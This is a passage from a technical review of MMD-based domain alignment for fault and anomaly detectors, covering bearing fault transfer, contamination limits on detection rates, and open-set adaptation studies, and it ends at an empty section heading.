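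Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift*, use a reconstruction task instead. They found that changes in lighting and camera angle made existing detectors raise many false alarms on normal aircraft-engine blades. Their detector hides parts of an image and learns to predict the features of the full image from what remains. They hope that relations between the parts of a normal blade change less than its appearance does. They report fewer false alarms than with earlier methods.

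More recent evidence on MMD comes from text classifiers, which, unlike anomaly detectors, are trained on examples of both classes. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) combined texts from two sources, made one label about four times as common in one source as in the other, and reversed this imbalance at test time. Accuracy on the worst combination of source and label, averaged over three data sets, was 0.57 with plain training, 0.58 with MMD, and 0.64 to 0.65 with training data resampled so that both sources had the same mix of labels.

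The causal argument partly explains the result. Because the source was associated with the label, the features should match within each label, whereas the standard MMD baseline aligns whole distributions. But a domain-adversarial method that conditions on the label scored only 0.56, so conditioning on the label was not enough. Resampling removes the association between source and label. A developer with only normal samples cannot balance the share of anomalies, but can balance known kinds of normal tissue across hospitals before adding an MMD penalty.

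## Machines with no recorded faults: moving a fault detector to new equipment

In the tissue experiments, every training hospital supplied normal samples and none supplied anomalies. Industrial machines often have a different imbalance. An older machine has run until it failed, leaving a record of healthy and faulty operation, while a newer one has only run normally. The newer machine's operator wants to catch its first fault. In *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets*, Wang, Li and Shi (2026) try to use the older machine's record to do this, with a classifier that combines MMD, domain-adversarial training and a correction based on the newer machine's healthy data.

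### Two bearings on one test rig

The source is a type 6210 ball bearing, and the target is a type 6011. Both ran on the same laboratory rig at 4,200 revolutions per minute, the 6210 under a radial load of 6.8 kN and the 6011 under 5.1 kN. The 6210 test lasted about 1,017 seconds before an automatic shutdown, and inspection found broken rivets and displaced balls. The 6011 test lasted about 3,738 seconds. Two accelerometers on the bearing housings recorded three channels of vibration at 20,000 samples per second.

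Wang, Li and Shi use only the last 40 seconds of each record. The source fault begins at 32 seconds. They place the target fault at 20 seconds, use the first 8 seconds as the healthy data for adaptation, and test on the remaining 32.

Each window covers 0.05 seconds, and a new one starts every 0.01 seconds. A window is labelled faulty if faults occupy more than 20% of the 0.05-second interval that begins two seconds after the window starts. The source has 3,796 windows, of which 799 (21%) are faulty by this rule. The target supplies about 800 healthy windows for adaptation, but neighbouring windows share 80% of their samples, so the 8 seconds they span contain only 160 non-overlapping windows.

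To label the source data, Wang, Li and Shi tracked a moving average of vibration strength and marked where it crossed a control limit. The average crossed the limit 0.75 seconds after the fault began on one channel and 3.25 seconds after on another. The third channel raised false alarms in the healthy period, so the flagged segments still had to be checked by hand.

The target's healthy data are less realistic than they sound, because they come from the last minute of a test that ran for over an hour and end only 12 seconds before the assumed fault. On a working machine, the healthy data might be months old when the first fault occurs, and normal vibration could have changed by then. The paper also gives no inspection result or control chart to support the 20-second boundary.

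### Four loss terms

The network, called ADANN, has an encoder, a classifier that outputs the probability of a fault, and a domain classifier that guesses which bearing a window came from. The encoder and the fault classifier minimise

L = L_y + L_ACD + L_MMD − αL_d,

with α = 1. The terms are as follows.

- L_y is the cross-entropy between the predicted fault probability and the label, on source windows only.
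- L_d is the domain classifier's own cross-entropy. The domain classifier minimises it, while the minus sign trains the encoder to increase it. In practice, a gradient reversal layer passes the features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back.
- L_MMD is the biased estimate of MMD² with a Gaussian kernel, computed on 128 windows from each bearing.
- L_ACD, the "adapted classification-domain" loss, is the average of −ln(1 − p) over the target's healthy windows, where p is the predicted fault probability. A healthy window with p = 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with p = 0.9 adds 2.3.

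Wang, Li and Shi use both adversarial training and MMD to align the domains because they expect adversarial training to match them globally but miss finer differences. MMD also needs no discriminator, so its training signal doesn't depend on how well a second network has trained.

They argue that L_y, L_d and L_MMD together leave the decision boundary uncalibrated. L_y evaluates the fault classifier on source windows, and the alignment terms compare features without using the classifier. Target features can therefore move close to the source features while some healthy target windows remain on the faulty side of the boundary. Only L_ACD applies the fault classifier to target data and penalises these false alarms.

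### Healthy windows matched to a mixture

The alignment terms have a more basic problem, which is that they match a source batch that is typically about 21% faulty to a target batch that is entirely healthy. Suppose the classifier is perfect on the source and alignment succeeds completely, so that both bearings' features have the same distribution. The classifier flags the faulty 21% of source windows, so it must also flag 21% of target windows, all of them false alarms.

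Wang, Li and Shi recognise the conflict and instead want healthy features from the two bearings to coincide while source faults stay separate. MMD² would then equal π² × MMD²(N, A), as it did for contaminated target data, except that π is now the faulty share of the source. Here π² is 0.044. If all healthy features sit at one point and all source faults sit two bandwidths away, the remaining loss is 0.077. Moving the faults to one bandwidth away reduces it to 0.035, so minimising the MMD term pulls source faults towards the healthy features.

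The theorem shows that the desired state is the best one for the adversarial term, provided the classifier makes no mistakes on source windows or healthy target windows. The bound is a special case of a 2019 result by Zhao and colleagues on how unequal class proportions limit alignment. The theorem doesn't show that training will reach this state, but it provides a useful check, since L_d should level off at about 1.23 on these data, compared with 1.39 if the domains were indistinguishable.

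The simplest remedy is to compute MMD between healthy source windows and healthy target windows, as the tissue study did across hospitals. The source labels make it easy to select the healthy source windows, and the domain classifier could use the same selection. Wang, Li and Shi instead use the whole source batch, healthy and faulty, in both the MMD and domain-classifier terms, and rely on the classification losses to keep the faults apart.

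Because the labels also cover upcoming faults, about a quarter of the "faulty" source windows end before the fault begins. If a developer selects healthy windows for alignment by the machine's current condition, these early windows are included, and alignment may teach the encoder to ignore the early signs it should detect. Selecting by label excludes them.

Adversarial alignment can greatly reduce accuracy when the source and target data contain different classes. Wang, Michau and Fink (2020), in *Missing-Class-Robust Domain Adaptation by Unilateral Alignment for Fault Diagnosis*, trained a network on labelled images of plain handwritten digits and unlabelled images of digits blended with colour photographs, then tested it on blended images of all ten digits. Accuracy was 57% without adaptation and 77% when the unlabelled images included every digit. It fell to 55% when they included only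 two digits and 27% when they included one. Training included a classification loss on the labelled source images throughout, but this did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

Their remedy first trains a network on the source alone and freezes it. A second network then aligns the domains, with a penalty for moving its source features away from the frozen network's, so the target features do most of the moving. With one digit in the target data, accuracy was 73%. Effects were much smaller on a bearing data set with two of ten classes in the target, where accuracy was 95.0% with source-only training, 95.3% with adversarial alignment and 96.6% with the remedy. Neither experiment used MMD, but the same penalty could be added to an MMD loss.

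### Detection rates, false alarms and lead time

The table gives means over five runs on the 6011 bearing, with a fixed alarm threshold of 0.5. Recall is the share of faulty windows flagged, precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The false-alarm rates are approximate, calculated from the mean recall, the mean precision and the share of test windows that are faulty (about two thirds).

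| Method | Loss terms | Recall | Precision | Healthy windows flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | L_y | 0.496 | 1.000 | 0% | 0.663 |
| MMD only | L_y, L_MMD | 0.519 | 0.963 | 4% | 0.672 |
| DANN | L_y, L_d | 0.730 | 0.925 | 12% | 0.813 |
| DANN + MMD | L_y, L_d, L_MMD | 0.744 | 0.918 | 13% | 0.822 |
| ADANN | all four | 0.710 | 0.9997 | 0.04% | 0.830 |

F1 is a poor guide here because a detector that flagged every window would score 0.80. Comparing the last two rows is more informative, and it shows that L_ACD almost eliminated false alarms but reduced recall by 3 points. Wang, Li and Shi calculate that this trade-off is worthwhile if a false alarm is more than about half as bad as a missed faulty window.

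However, the healthy part of the test lasts only about 10 seconds. ADANN's precision implies roughly two false alarms across all five runs, which is too little evidence to estimate a daily or monthly rate.

The paper does not report how long before a fault the alarm sounds. The two-second horizon only determines the labels. A recall of 71% could include alarms before the fault, but if ADANN's correct alarms formed one unbroken run to the end of the test, the first would come almost 4 seconds after the fault began. The time of the first lasting alarm in each run would show whether ADANN gives advance warning.

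### What MMD contributed

The ablation isolates the effect of MMD only in the simpler models. Adding MMD raised F1 by 0.009 for both source-only training and DANN. The standard errors of these differences are about 0.021 and 0.014, respectively, so neither gain is distinguishable from chance. MMD did reduce the standard deviation of DANN's recall over the five runs, from 0.048 to 0.005.

The study didn't test the full model without MMD, so its results don't show what MMD adds once L_ACD is present. It also didn't test L_y and L_ACD together without alignment, which would show whether ADANN needs alignment.

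Another reason for caution is that the weak result may reflect the bandwidth more than the method. Wang, Li and Shi fixed σ at 1.0 and do not mention tuning it, using the median heuristic or normalising the features. If typical distances between features were much larger than 1, MMD would have had almost no gradient, as in the earlier 100-dimensional example.

Further tests with artificial noise in the target data gave mixed results:

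- With random shocks, MMD raised mean F1 in all six comparisons, three with source-only training and three with DANN. At the lowest shock level, it took DANN from 0.28 to 0.56, so the kernel clearly had some effect there.
- With white noise in the healthy period and growing noise in the faulty one, MMD lowered the mean F1 of source-only training in all 12 settings. Its effect on DANN was small and went both ways.
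- With added harmonic vibration, MMD did not help, and every method except ADANN flagged nearly all windows.

Nothing in the paper explains why MMD should help with shocks and not with the other disturbances.

### Unbalance in a rotating shaft

MMD made a much larger difference in *Domain-Shift Aware Neural Networks for Unbalance Characterization in Rotating Systems* (Junqueira, Umezu and colleagues, 2026). The network estimates the size of an unbalanced mass on a shaft, in grams, instead of raising an alarm. The masses were 0, 2.1, 5.0, 7.9 and 10.8 g, and the network trained without the 2.1 g and 7.9 g cases. In the source domain, the main shaft ran alone. In the target domain, a belt connected it to a second rotating shaft, which changed the vibration. An accelerometer took 1,000 readings per second for about ten minutes in each condition, and each one-second window was a separate sample.

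Junqueira and colleagues used a Student's t kernel, which falls off slowly, like the inverse multiquadric. The weight on MMD rose from 0 to 10 during training, reaching 5 after about a tenth of the epochs. For the comparison without MMD, they used the same network with the weight at zero. The table shows the root-mean-square error in grams when the second shaft was balanced.

| Speed | Without MMD | With MMD |
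|---|---|---|
| 500 rpm | 18.179 | 1.876 |
| 1,000 rpm | 5.936 | 0.278 |

At 2,000 rpm, the error with MMD was 0.405 g, and the network without it again did worse than always guessing the average mass. With an unbalanced second shaft, errors with MMD rose to 0.361 g at 1,000 rpm and 0.654 g at 2,000 rpm. The published results don't include the spread across training runs, but ordinary run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

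These results may still overstate the need for MMD. A constant guess would have an error of about 3.9 g, so the unaligned network failed badly at both speeds in the table. Junqueira and colleagues scaled the target signals by the source's mean and standard deviation to keep target information out of preprocessing. But MMD uses unlabelled target data anyway, so a fairer baseline would use that data to rescale the signals. That might remove part of the shift without any alignment loss.

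The target data also appear to cover the same masses as the source data, so matching whole distributions is reasonable. A new machine with no faults would supply only the 0 g case. If training then matched its features exactly to an equal mix of 0, 5.0 and 10.8 g, the network's predictions for a balanced shaft would average about 5.3 g.

The results at 500 rpm show that a low MMD does not guarantee useful features. The loss stayed low and the two domains largely overlapped when mapped, but different masses overlapped too. Junqueira and colleagues attribute this to the weak vibration at low speed.

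### Healthy data on both sides

*Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (Sun and Fink, 2025) provides a comparison without the mismatch. Sun and Fink trained an autoencoder on healthy data from industrial flow facilities, which move mixtures such as air and water through pipes, and used its reconstruction error to detect faults. Their MMD baseline aligns healthy source data with healthy target data. Each fault at the Cranfield facility had 2,500 healthy target samples available for adaptation. The table gives F1 and AUROC for the unadapted baseline and the MMD baseline.

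| Cranfield fault | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Air line blockage | 0.43 → 0.47 | 0.61 → 0.64 |
| Water line blockage | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.66 |
| Separator input blockage | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.73 → 0.73 |
| Open bypass | 0.53 → 0.56 | 0.65 → 0.66 |
| Slugging (surging flow) | 0.85 → 0.89 | 0.86 → 0.90 |
| Pressurised line | 0.94 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 1.00 |

MMD never lowered a score here, but the average gain was only about 3 points on either measure. At a second facility, PRONTO, with 500 target samples, the effects were larger and less consistent. F1 for diverted flow rose from 0.11 to 0.51, while F1 for an air leak fell from 0.62 to 0.51. Matching healthy data with healthy data evidently doesn't guarantee that a detector stays sensitive to every fault.

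Sun and Fink suggest that MMD overfits the few target samples, particularly those from steady operation, and then does worse when conditions change. But in their breakdown of the separator fault, MMD raised F1 from 0.64 to 0.79 under changing conditions and lowered it from 0.71 to 0.64 in one of the two steady tests, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

Their alternative, TARD, keeps the autoencoder fixed and adds a small network that corrects its predictions using only control variables, such as the input flow rates. Because the correction doesn't use sensor readings, the detector can't learn to accept a fault that appears only in them. TARD averaged an F1 of 0.81 on the Cranfield faults, compared with 0.71 for MMD. It needs a clear division between the settings an operator chooses and the measurements that reveal a fault, and many other monitors don't have one.

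### What a source threshold is worth

Alignment does not make a threshold from the source machine safe to reuse. In the bearing study, the unadapted classifier raised no false alarms on the target at a threshold of 0.5. After adversarial alignment, with or without MMD, the classifier detected many more faults, but the same threshold also flagged 12% to 13% of healthy windows.

Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization*, describe the same difficulty in detectors of abnormal sounds. The scores shift because the domains differ acoustically and in how much training data they supply. They rescale the scores using local density so that a single threshold works better for both domains.

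Where the threshold is set can matter more than how well a detector ranks inputs. For the air line blockage at Cranfield, TARD had the same AUROC as the unadapted autoencoder, 0.61, but raised F1 from 0.43 to 0.70. MMD had a higher AUROC, 0.64, but an F1 of only 0.47. All three methods set their thresholds from the target's healthy data, so doing this doesn't ensure a good operating point.

L_ACD can be seen as calibration during training. At a threshold of 0.5, the false-alarm rate on the adaptation windows cannot exceed L_ACD/ln 2, so a loss of 0.01 limits it to 1.4%. This limit applies only to the windows used in training. Judging by its precision and recall, ADANN still flagged roughly 40% to 60% of later healthy windows when harmonic vibration was added. Wang, Li and Shi did not compare L_ACD with the simpler option of keeping DANN + MMD and using held-out healthy data to set a higher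 threshold, which might have raised precision and lowered recall to much the same extent as L_ACD.

Setting a threshold this way takes more healthy data than the bearing study had. Suppose an operator scores 160 separate healthy windows held out of training and sets the threshold at the highest score. If later healthy windows behave the same way, each has a 1 in 161 chance of exceeding it. At 20 separate windows per second, that is a false alarm about every 8 seconds. Limiting false alarms to one a day would require a rate of about 1 in 1.7 million windows. Requiring several high scores in a row reduces false alarms, but the operator still needs healthy data from the full range of normal operation.

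The new machine's healthy data provide no estimate of how many of its faults will fall below the threshold. The best available substitute is to apply the new threshold to the source machine's recorded faults, using the aligned encoder, and measure the share it catches. That share is probably an optimistic estimate, because the classifier was trained on those faults, and the new machine may fail differently. A threshold set on the source machine is therefore provisional at most, and the source faults are more useful for checking the new threshold.

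## Unlabelled target data that contain unknown classes

The bearing and flow-facility studies aligned on healthy target data because someone knew when each machine was healthy. A hospital or network operator who just collects recent inputs can't be sure those inputs are free of anomalies. How much harm alignment can do then depends largely on the contamination rate, the share of anomalies in the target data.

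### How much an exactly aligned monitor can catch

Suppose the source data are all normal and the monitor's threshold flags a share a of them. Suppose also that alignment is exact, so the features have the same distribution in both domains, and that the score depends only on the features. The scores then have the same distribution too, and the monitor flags the same share a of target inputs. Call the contamination rate e (the first section wrote it as π). Every flagged target input is either a false alarm or a detected anomaly, so

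(1 − e) × FPR + e × TPR = a,

where FPR is the share of normal target inputs that the monitor flags and TPR is the share of anomalies that it flags. The first term cannot be negative, so TPR is at most a/e.

With a = 5% and e = 20%, the monitor can catch at most 25% of the anomalies, and it reaches 25% only if it raises no false alarms in the target domain. If e is instead 1%, the monitor could catch every anomaly and still flag 4% of normal inputs.

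Exact alignment fixes only the total share of flagged inputs, so the monitor may catch fewer anomalies than the ceiling allows. If the anomalies are spread over the source features just as normal inputs are, the monitor catches 5% of them, which is no better than chance. If they coincide with the most unusual 20% of source features, AUROC within the target is 1, but the source threshold still misses three quarters of them. Lowering the threshold would catch them all but would also flag 20% of normal source inputs. The loss does not favour this second arrangement over the first.

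If contamination in the target data lowers the ceiling on TPR, the ceiling stays low even when anomalies later become rare, because TPR depends on where the encoder puts anomalies, not on how common they are. For example, if an operator aligns the encoder on a week of traffic in which 20% of connections are attacks, the monitor will still miss at least 75% of attacks of the same kinds once they have become rare.

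Alignment is inexact in practice, so the monitor may flag more or less than a share a of the target data. The same calculation works with the share it actually flags. For example, if an operator suspects that 20% of the target data are anomalies and the monitor flags 6% of the data, the operator can conclude without any labels that the monitor misses at least 70% of the anomalies. The limit on reusing a source threshold does not apply to scores that use more than the aligned features, such as a reconstruction error.

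### When anomalies affect the loss

Training may never approach exact alignment, because rare anomalies contribute very little to the loss. As the first section showed, once the normal features match, the remaining MMD² is e² times the MMD² between anomalies and normal inputs. With a Gaussian kernel, this remainder is at most 2e². The square arises because the pull on each anomaly and the number of anomalies in a batch are both proportional to e.

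The table uses one-dimensional features with σ = 1. Normal features have mean 0, anomalies have mean 4, and both have standard deviation 1.

| Contamination rate e | Ceiling on TPR at a = 5% | Remaining MMD² in the example | Largest possible, 2e² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 5% | 100% | 0.0027 | 0.005 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.043 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.27 | 0.5 |

The unbiased estimate of squared MMD between two batches of 32 from the same normal distribution varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.024. This noise shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the batch size. The anomalies' contribution exceeds one standard deviation of the noise only when the contamination rate e is above about 15% for batches of 32, or about 5% for batches of 320. At 1% contamination, most batches of 32 contain no anomalies.

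The loss can still move rare anomalies, even if noise hides its effect on them in a single batch. Over thousands of training steps, the noise averages out, while a small pull in a constant direction can accumulate. Whether the pull accumulates depends on how strongly the other loss terms counteract it, and a detector trained without anomalies has no term that does so directly.

The e² rule also applies only after the normal features match. Before that, the loss pulls all target features towards the source, and its effect on anomalies doesn't shrink with e in the same way. If the domain shift moved normal inputs and anomalies by the same amount, undoing the shift is harmless, as in the example where alignment moved an anomaly from 0 to −3 and made it detectable. If anomalies lie on the side away from the source, the same movement can carry them into the normal region.

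### Different anomaly rates in the two domains

Sometimes the source has labelled anomalies as well, but at a different rate. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a lower bound for this case, which Wang, Li and Shi adapted for their bearing classifier. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance d, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If d(labels) ≥ d(features), then

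source error + target error ≥ ½ (d(labels) − d(features))².

Here d(labels) compares the class proportions in the two domains, and d(features) compares the feature distributions. The argument is that a classifier cannot make two feature distributions more different than they already are. If the features match closely, the predicted class proportions must also match closely, so they can't be right in both domains when the true proportions differ.

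If the features are aligned exactly, d(features) is zero and a simpler argument gives a stronger bound. The monitor then flags the same share of inputs in both domains. In each domain, its error rate is at least the difference between that share and the true anomaly rate, so the two error rates add up to at least the difference between the two anomaly rates.

| Anomaly rate, source and target | Bound of Zhao and colleagues | Difference in rates |
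|---|---|---|
| 0% and 1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 0% and 20% | 5.4% | 20% |
| 5% and 20% | 2.0% | 15% |
| 10% and 40% | 4.6% | 30% |

The last row corresponds to the two hospitals in the tissue section. Tumour patches make up 30% of the second hospital's data, and exact alignment would hide them.

When the source is all normal, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an error rate of zero in the source and e in the target. An exactly aligned monitor therefore can't achieve a lower sum of the two error rates. The aligned monitor may still be worth having, since a missed tumour usually does more harm than a false alarm, but accuracy is the wrong way to judge it.

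The published bound has the advantage of also covering inexact alignment, but it is hard to use during training because a small MMD on a batch doesn't mean that the Jensen–Shannon distance is small.

Alignment can also fail when the anomaly rates are equal. In a counterexample from Zhao and colleagues, source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and target inputs between 1 and 2. Source inputs above −½ and target inputs below 1½ belong to class 1, so a classifier that assigns class 1 to everything between −½ and 1½ is perfect on both domains. An encoder that adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs matches the distributions exactly, but it maps source and target inputs with opposite labels to the same points. The source and target errors of any classifier trained on the encoded inputs then sum to 1, although the lower bound is zero because both domains have the same class proportions.

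Zhao and colleagues trained a domain-adversarial network on four transfers between data sets of handwritten and street-number digits, in which the digits occur in different proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This fits the theory, but a network that overfitted the source might behave similarly.

*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) gives a simpler example. Two equally common classes have features centred at −2 and 2 with standard deviation 1, and the classifier splits them at 0, with an error of 2.3%. In the target, seven eighths of inputs belong to the lower class and nothing else changes. Matching the target's mean to the source's moves the lower class from −2 to −½, which raises the error to 27%. Burns and Steinhardt matched means and variances rather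 than minimising MMD, but an MMD loss with a wide kernel also mostly compares means.

### An open-set classifier with and without MMD

In open-set domain adaptation, the source data contain labelled examples of known classes, and the unlabelled target data contain those classes plus others. The model must classify examples of the known classes and reject the rest as "unknown". *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Saito, Yamamoto et al., 2018) includes a baseline that shows the effect of MMD in this setting.

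They trained a network on the source, with or without a DAN-style MMD loss, and then trained an open-set support vector machine on the source features. This classifier rejects an input if no known class has a probability above a fixed threshold of 0.1. In the Office tests, 10 or 20 of the 31 object categories were known and 11 were unknown. In the VisDA test, the source was computer-rendered images of vehicles, and the target was photographs of vehicles and six other kinds of object. In the digit tests, 0 to 4 were known and 5 to 9 were unknown. Each result is the mean of three runs.

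The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with MMD. The unknown-class figures in the Office rows are approximations calculated from the published averages with and without the unknown class.

| Test | Known classes | Unknown inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Office, 10 known, AlexNet | 37.2 → 28.5 | 88 → 95 |
| Office, 10 known, VGG | 63.5 → 64.2 | 83 → 87 |
| Office, 20 known, VGG | 61.7 → 58.3 | 62 → 72 |
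| VisDA, AlexNet | 34.5 → 33.2 | 57.4 → 61.3 |
| VisDA, VGG | 54.9 → 56.0 | 38.0 → 44.8 |
| SVHN to MNIST digits | 63.1 → 64.7 | 10.5 → 12.2 |
| USPS to MNIST digits | 32.3 → 58.9 | 97.5 → 82.1 |
| MNIST to USPS digits | 77.9 → 79.8 | 89.0 → 81.0 |

MMD reduced the rejection of unknowns only in the two transfers between MNIST and USPS, by 15 and 8 points. On the object photographs, it increased their rejection in all five tests and lowered accuracy on known classes in three. Saito and colleagues attribute the losses to unknown target images disturbing the alignment of the known ones, which is plausible. The usual worry, however, is that alignment makes unknowns look normal, and on photographs the classifier became more likely to reject them. The results use one fixed threshold and don't include AUROC, so they don't show whether unknowns became easier to separate or the classifier just rejected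 more of everything.

The digit results also indicate that MMD was far from exact alignment. About half of the MNIST target images are unknown digits. If the threshold rejected 5% of source images, exact alignment would mean rejecting 5% of target images too, and therefore at most about 10% of the unknown digits. The MMD model rejected 82% of them. Domain-adversarial training came closer to exact alignment. On the same transfer, it classified 92.4% of known digits correctly and rejected 0.9% of unknown ones.

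The bandwidths may be part of the reason. The appendix lists five Gaussian kernels with standard deviations from 0.1 down to 0.00001, applied to a layer of 100 normalised features. Typical distances in that layer should be several units, so such narrow kernels would give almost no gradient. But MMD evidently changed the results, so the listed numbers may be multipliers of the squared distance, which would make the bandwidths a sensible 2 to 220. Saito and colleagues also stopped the MMD and adversarial baselines on Office after 50 epochs because performance dropped around then, which a developer without target labels could not have seen. They ran their own method for 500 epochs.

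Their own method lets the encoder either align a target image with the known classes or separate it from them. The classifier has an extra output for "unknown" and is trained to push this output towards 0.5 for every target image, while the encoder is trained to move it away from 0.5 in either direction. With AlexNet and 10 known Office classes, accuracy on known classes rose to 80.2%. The method still needs a good final step for rejecting inputs. In a test on street-number digits without domain shift, its own classifier rejected only 19.2% of unknown digits, but an open-set support vector machine on the same features rejected 93.1%.

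### Newer cross-domain results

*Your Data Is Not Perfect* (Fang, Easwaran and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 methods on out-of-distribution detection across domains with unequal class sizes. In DomainNet, the data set with the most classes, the source had 45 classes of image and the target had the same 45 plus 300 others. Each method's score, in per cent, was the harmonic mean of its accuracy on known classes and the share of unknown images it rejected.

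| Method | DomainNet | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 19.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 |
| Energy score | 36.2 | 44.1 | 25.5 |
| Method of Saito and colleagues | 62.0 | 55.5 | 45.1 |
| OVANet | 66.4 | 57.6 | 48.7 |
| UASA (Fang and colleagues) | 70.0 | 61.1 | 52.4 |

The first two methods, which score a classifier's outputs without adapting to the target, did much worse than the methods below them. Poorly chosen thresholds may explain part of the gap, because the harmonic mean depends on one threshold and falls to zero if a method rejects every sample or none.

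The comparison has no MMD baseline. Fang and colleagues warn that forcing whole domains together could misalign them badly, so UASA pulls each target image towards a similar class prototype or another similar target image. It then sets a separate rejection threshold for each predicted class. On VisDA-C, removing the alignment step lowered the mean score by 5.9 points and removing the adaptive thresholds lowered it by 4.7. (As printed, the formula never gives a positive threshold, so it would reject practically every image. The experiments must have used a different version.)

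The most favourable evidence for MMD on contaminated data comes from satellite and aerial images that record many wavelengths per pixel. *SoDa2* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aligned spectral and spatial features separately, using target images that contained unknown kinds of land cover. The table gives accuracy (%) without MMD and with both MMD terms.

| Transfer | Known classes | Unknown classes |
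|---|---|---|
| Pavia University to Pavia Centre | 59.4 → 70.5 | 66.7 → 94.3 |
| Houston 2013 to Houston 2018 | 51.2 → 59.0 | 31.4 → 72.3 |
| Two satellites over Yancheng | 58.3 → 92.1 | 47.1 → 97.4 |

These gains are consistent with the a/e limit because the detector has a second encoder that no alignment loss updates, so it can keep information that alignment removes from the first. The score is the squared cosine similarity between a pixel's aligned features and its features from the second encoder. Liu and colleagues fit two bell curves to the target's scores and label the group with the higher mean as unknown, without using a source threshold.

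The published training objective has no term to train the second encoder, so it is unclear what that encoder learns or why known and unknown classes should differ in similarity. The paper also doesn't report how much the results vary across runs. On Houston, aligning only the spectral features lowered the detection of unknown classes from 31.4% to 30.4%. Fitting two groups also assumes that unknowns exist. On target data with no anomalies, the method would probably still split the normal pixels into two groups and label one unknown.

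*A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) finds that studies of models that adapt during use often don't report how many unknown inputs the model correctly rejects. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the detector got worse while accuracy on known classes improved.

### Aligning only part of the data

Most remedies try to exclude suspected unknowns from the alignment. In its survey, *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) describes Separate to Adapt, which trains a classifier to separate shared from unknown classes and then aligns the domains by adversarial learning. Universal Adaptation Network instead gives each sample a higher weight if it seems to belong to a shared class. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) notes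 that most such methods rely on thresholds to detect the unknowns.

Whether filtering helps depends on the first detector. If it removes a share r of anomalies and a share f of normal inputs, the contamination rate among the remaining data is

e′ = e(1 − r) / (e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f)).

If the contamination rate e is 20%, a detector with r = 60% and f = 10% lowers it to 10%. This reduces the factor e² to a quarter of its original value and raises the ceiling for the remaining anomalies from 25% to 50%. If r = f, filtering leaves the contamination rate unchanged. If the domain shift makes normal inputs look more anomalous than the anomalies, so that r = 30% and f = 60%, filtering raises the contamination rate from 20% to 30%.

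Even a useful filter is biased. The anomalies it misses are the ones that look most normal, and the normal inputs it discards are often the ones that have shifted most and most need alignment. Down-weighting suspected unknowns avoids a hard cut-off but has the same bias.

Researchers also disagree about whether to separate unknown classes before adapting or to do both at once. *In defense of the two-stage framework for open-set domain adaptive semantic segmentation* (2026) argues that doing both at once harms performance on known classes and means the model learns unknown ones poorly. Liu and colleagues prefer a single stage because it needs less computation. A separate first stage has to find the anomalies before alignment has removed any of the shift, when the detector is least reliable.

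Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) show in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* that without restrictions on how the known classes shift, no algorithm can guarantee better-than-chance performance, even if a perfect detector exists. Their guarantee requires that the novel class be separable from the known classes and that every kind of known-class input in the target also occur in the source. The second condition allows the mix of known inputs to change, but it excludes shifts such as a new scanner that makes every image look different, and handling such shifts is a main reason to use alignment.

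CoLOR, the method proposed by Chaudhari and colleagues, looks for a rule that flags a chosen share of the target data and as little of the source data as possible. This is almost the opposite of alignment, since exact alignment would make every rule flag equal shares of both. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear setting with a rare novel class, CoLOR's AUROC exceeds 0.9 while that of a classifier trained to distinguish the domains falls below 0.5. The classifier fails because it learns the shift in known inputs instead of detecting the novel class. They also report that CoLOR outperformed existing methods on photographs and product reviews in which the novel class made up roughly 7% to 16% of the target data on average.

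A second remedy is to align the domains class by class, as *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proposes for domains with different class proportions. This handles harmless differences in the mix of data well but, like CPDA, uses the network's own predictions in place of target labels. In *Cross-domain error minimization for unsupervised domain adaptation*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) warn that wrong predictions accumulate during training, so they start with the most confident target samples and gradually add the others. Confidence is a weak safeguard against an unknown object that closely resembles a known class, and for a monitor with a single "normal" class, aligning by class amounts to filtering.

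The remaining option is to align fewer layers. Burns and Steinhardt updated a network's normalisation statistics on corrupted images from a subset of ten classes. With only one class present, accuracy fell below 50%, but it stayed high when they left the last 16 of the 37 normalisation layers unchanged. Leaving the first layers unchanged did not help. They attribute this to early layers being general and late layers being class-specific, the same contrast that led Long and colleagues to align the last layers in DAN. For a monitor trained on data that may be contaminated, it may be safer to apply an MMD loss to earlier layers, although none of these studies tested that.

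Reducing the loss weight or stopping training earlier limits the damage as well as the risk of collapse, but choosing the weight or stopping point well requires labelled anomalies. A quick partial check is to score the target data with the encoder from before and after alignment and have a person inspect the inputs whose anomaly scores fell most. These will include normal inputs that the detector rightly no longer flags and any anomalies that it could detect only before alignment.

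## Detectors trained on one kind of image: what is lost when domain information is removed

A network can lose information about the domain even without an alignment loss. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens when a classifier's training images all come from one narrow domain, such as satellite photographs or slides of colon tissue. If every training image is a tissue slide, features that identify an image as a slide don't help to tell one disease from another, so training doesn't reward the network for learning them. A detector that relies on the network's features may then fail to flag an image of a handwritten digit among the slides.

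### The theorem and its assumptions

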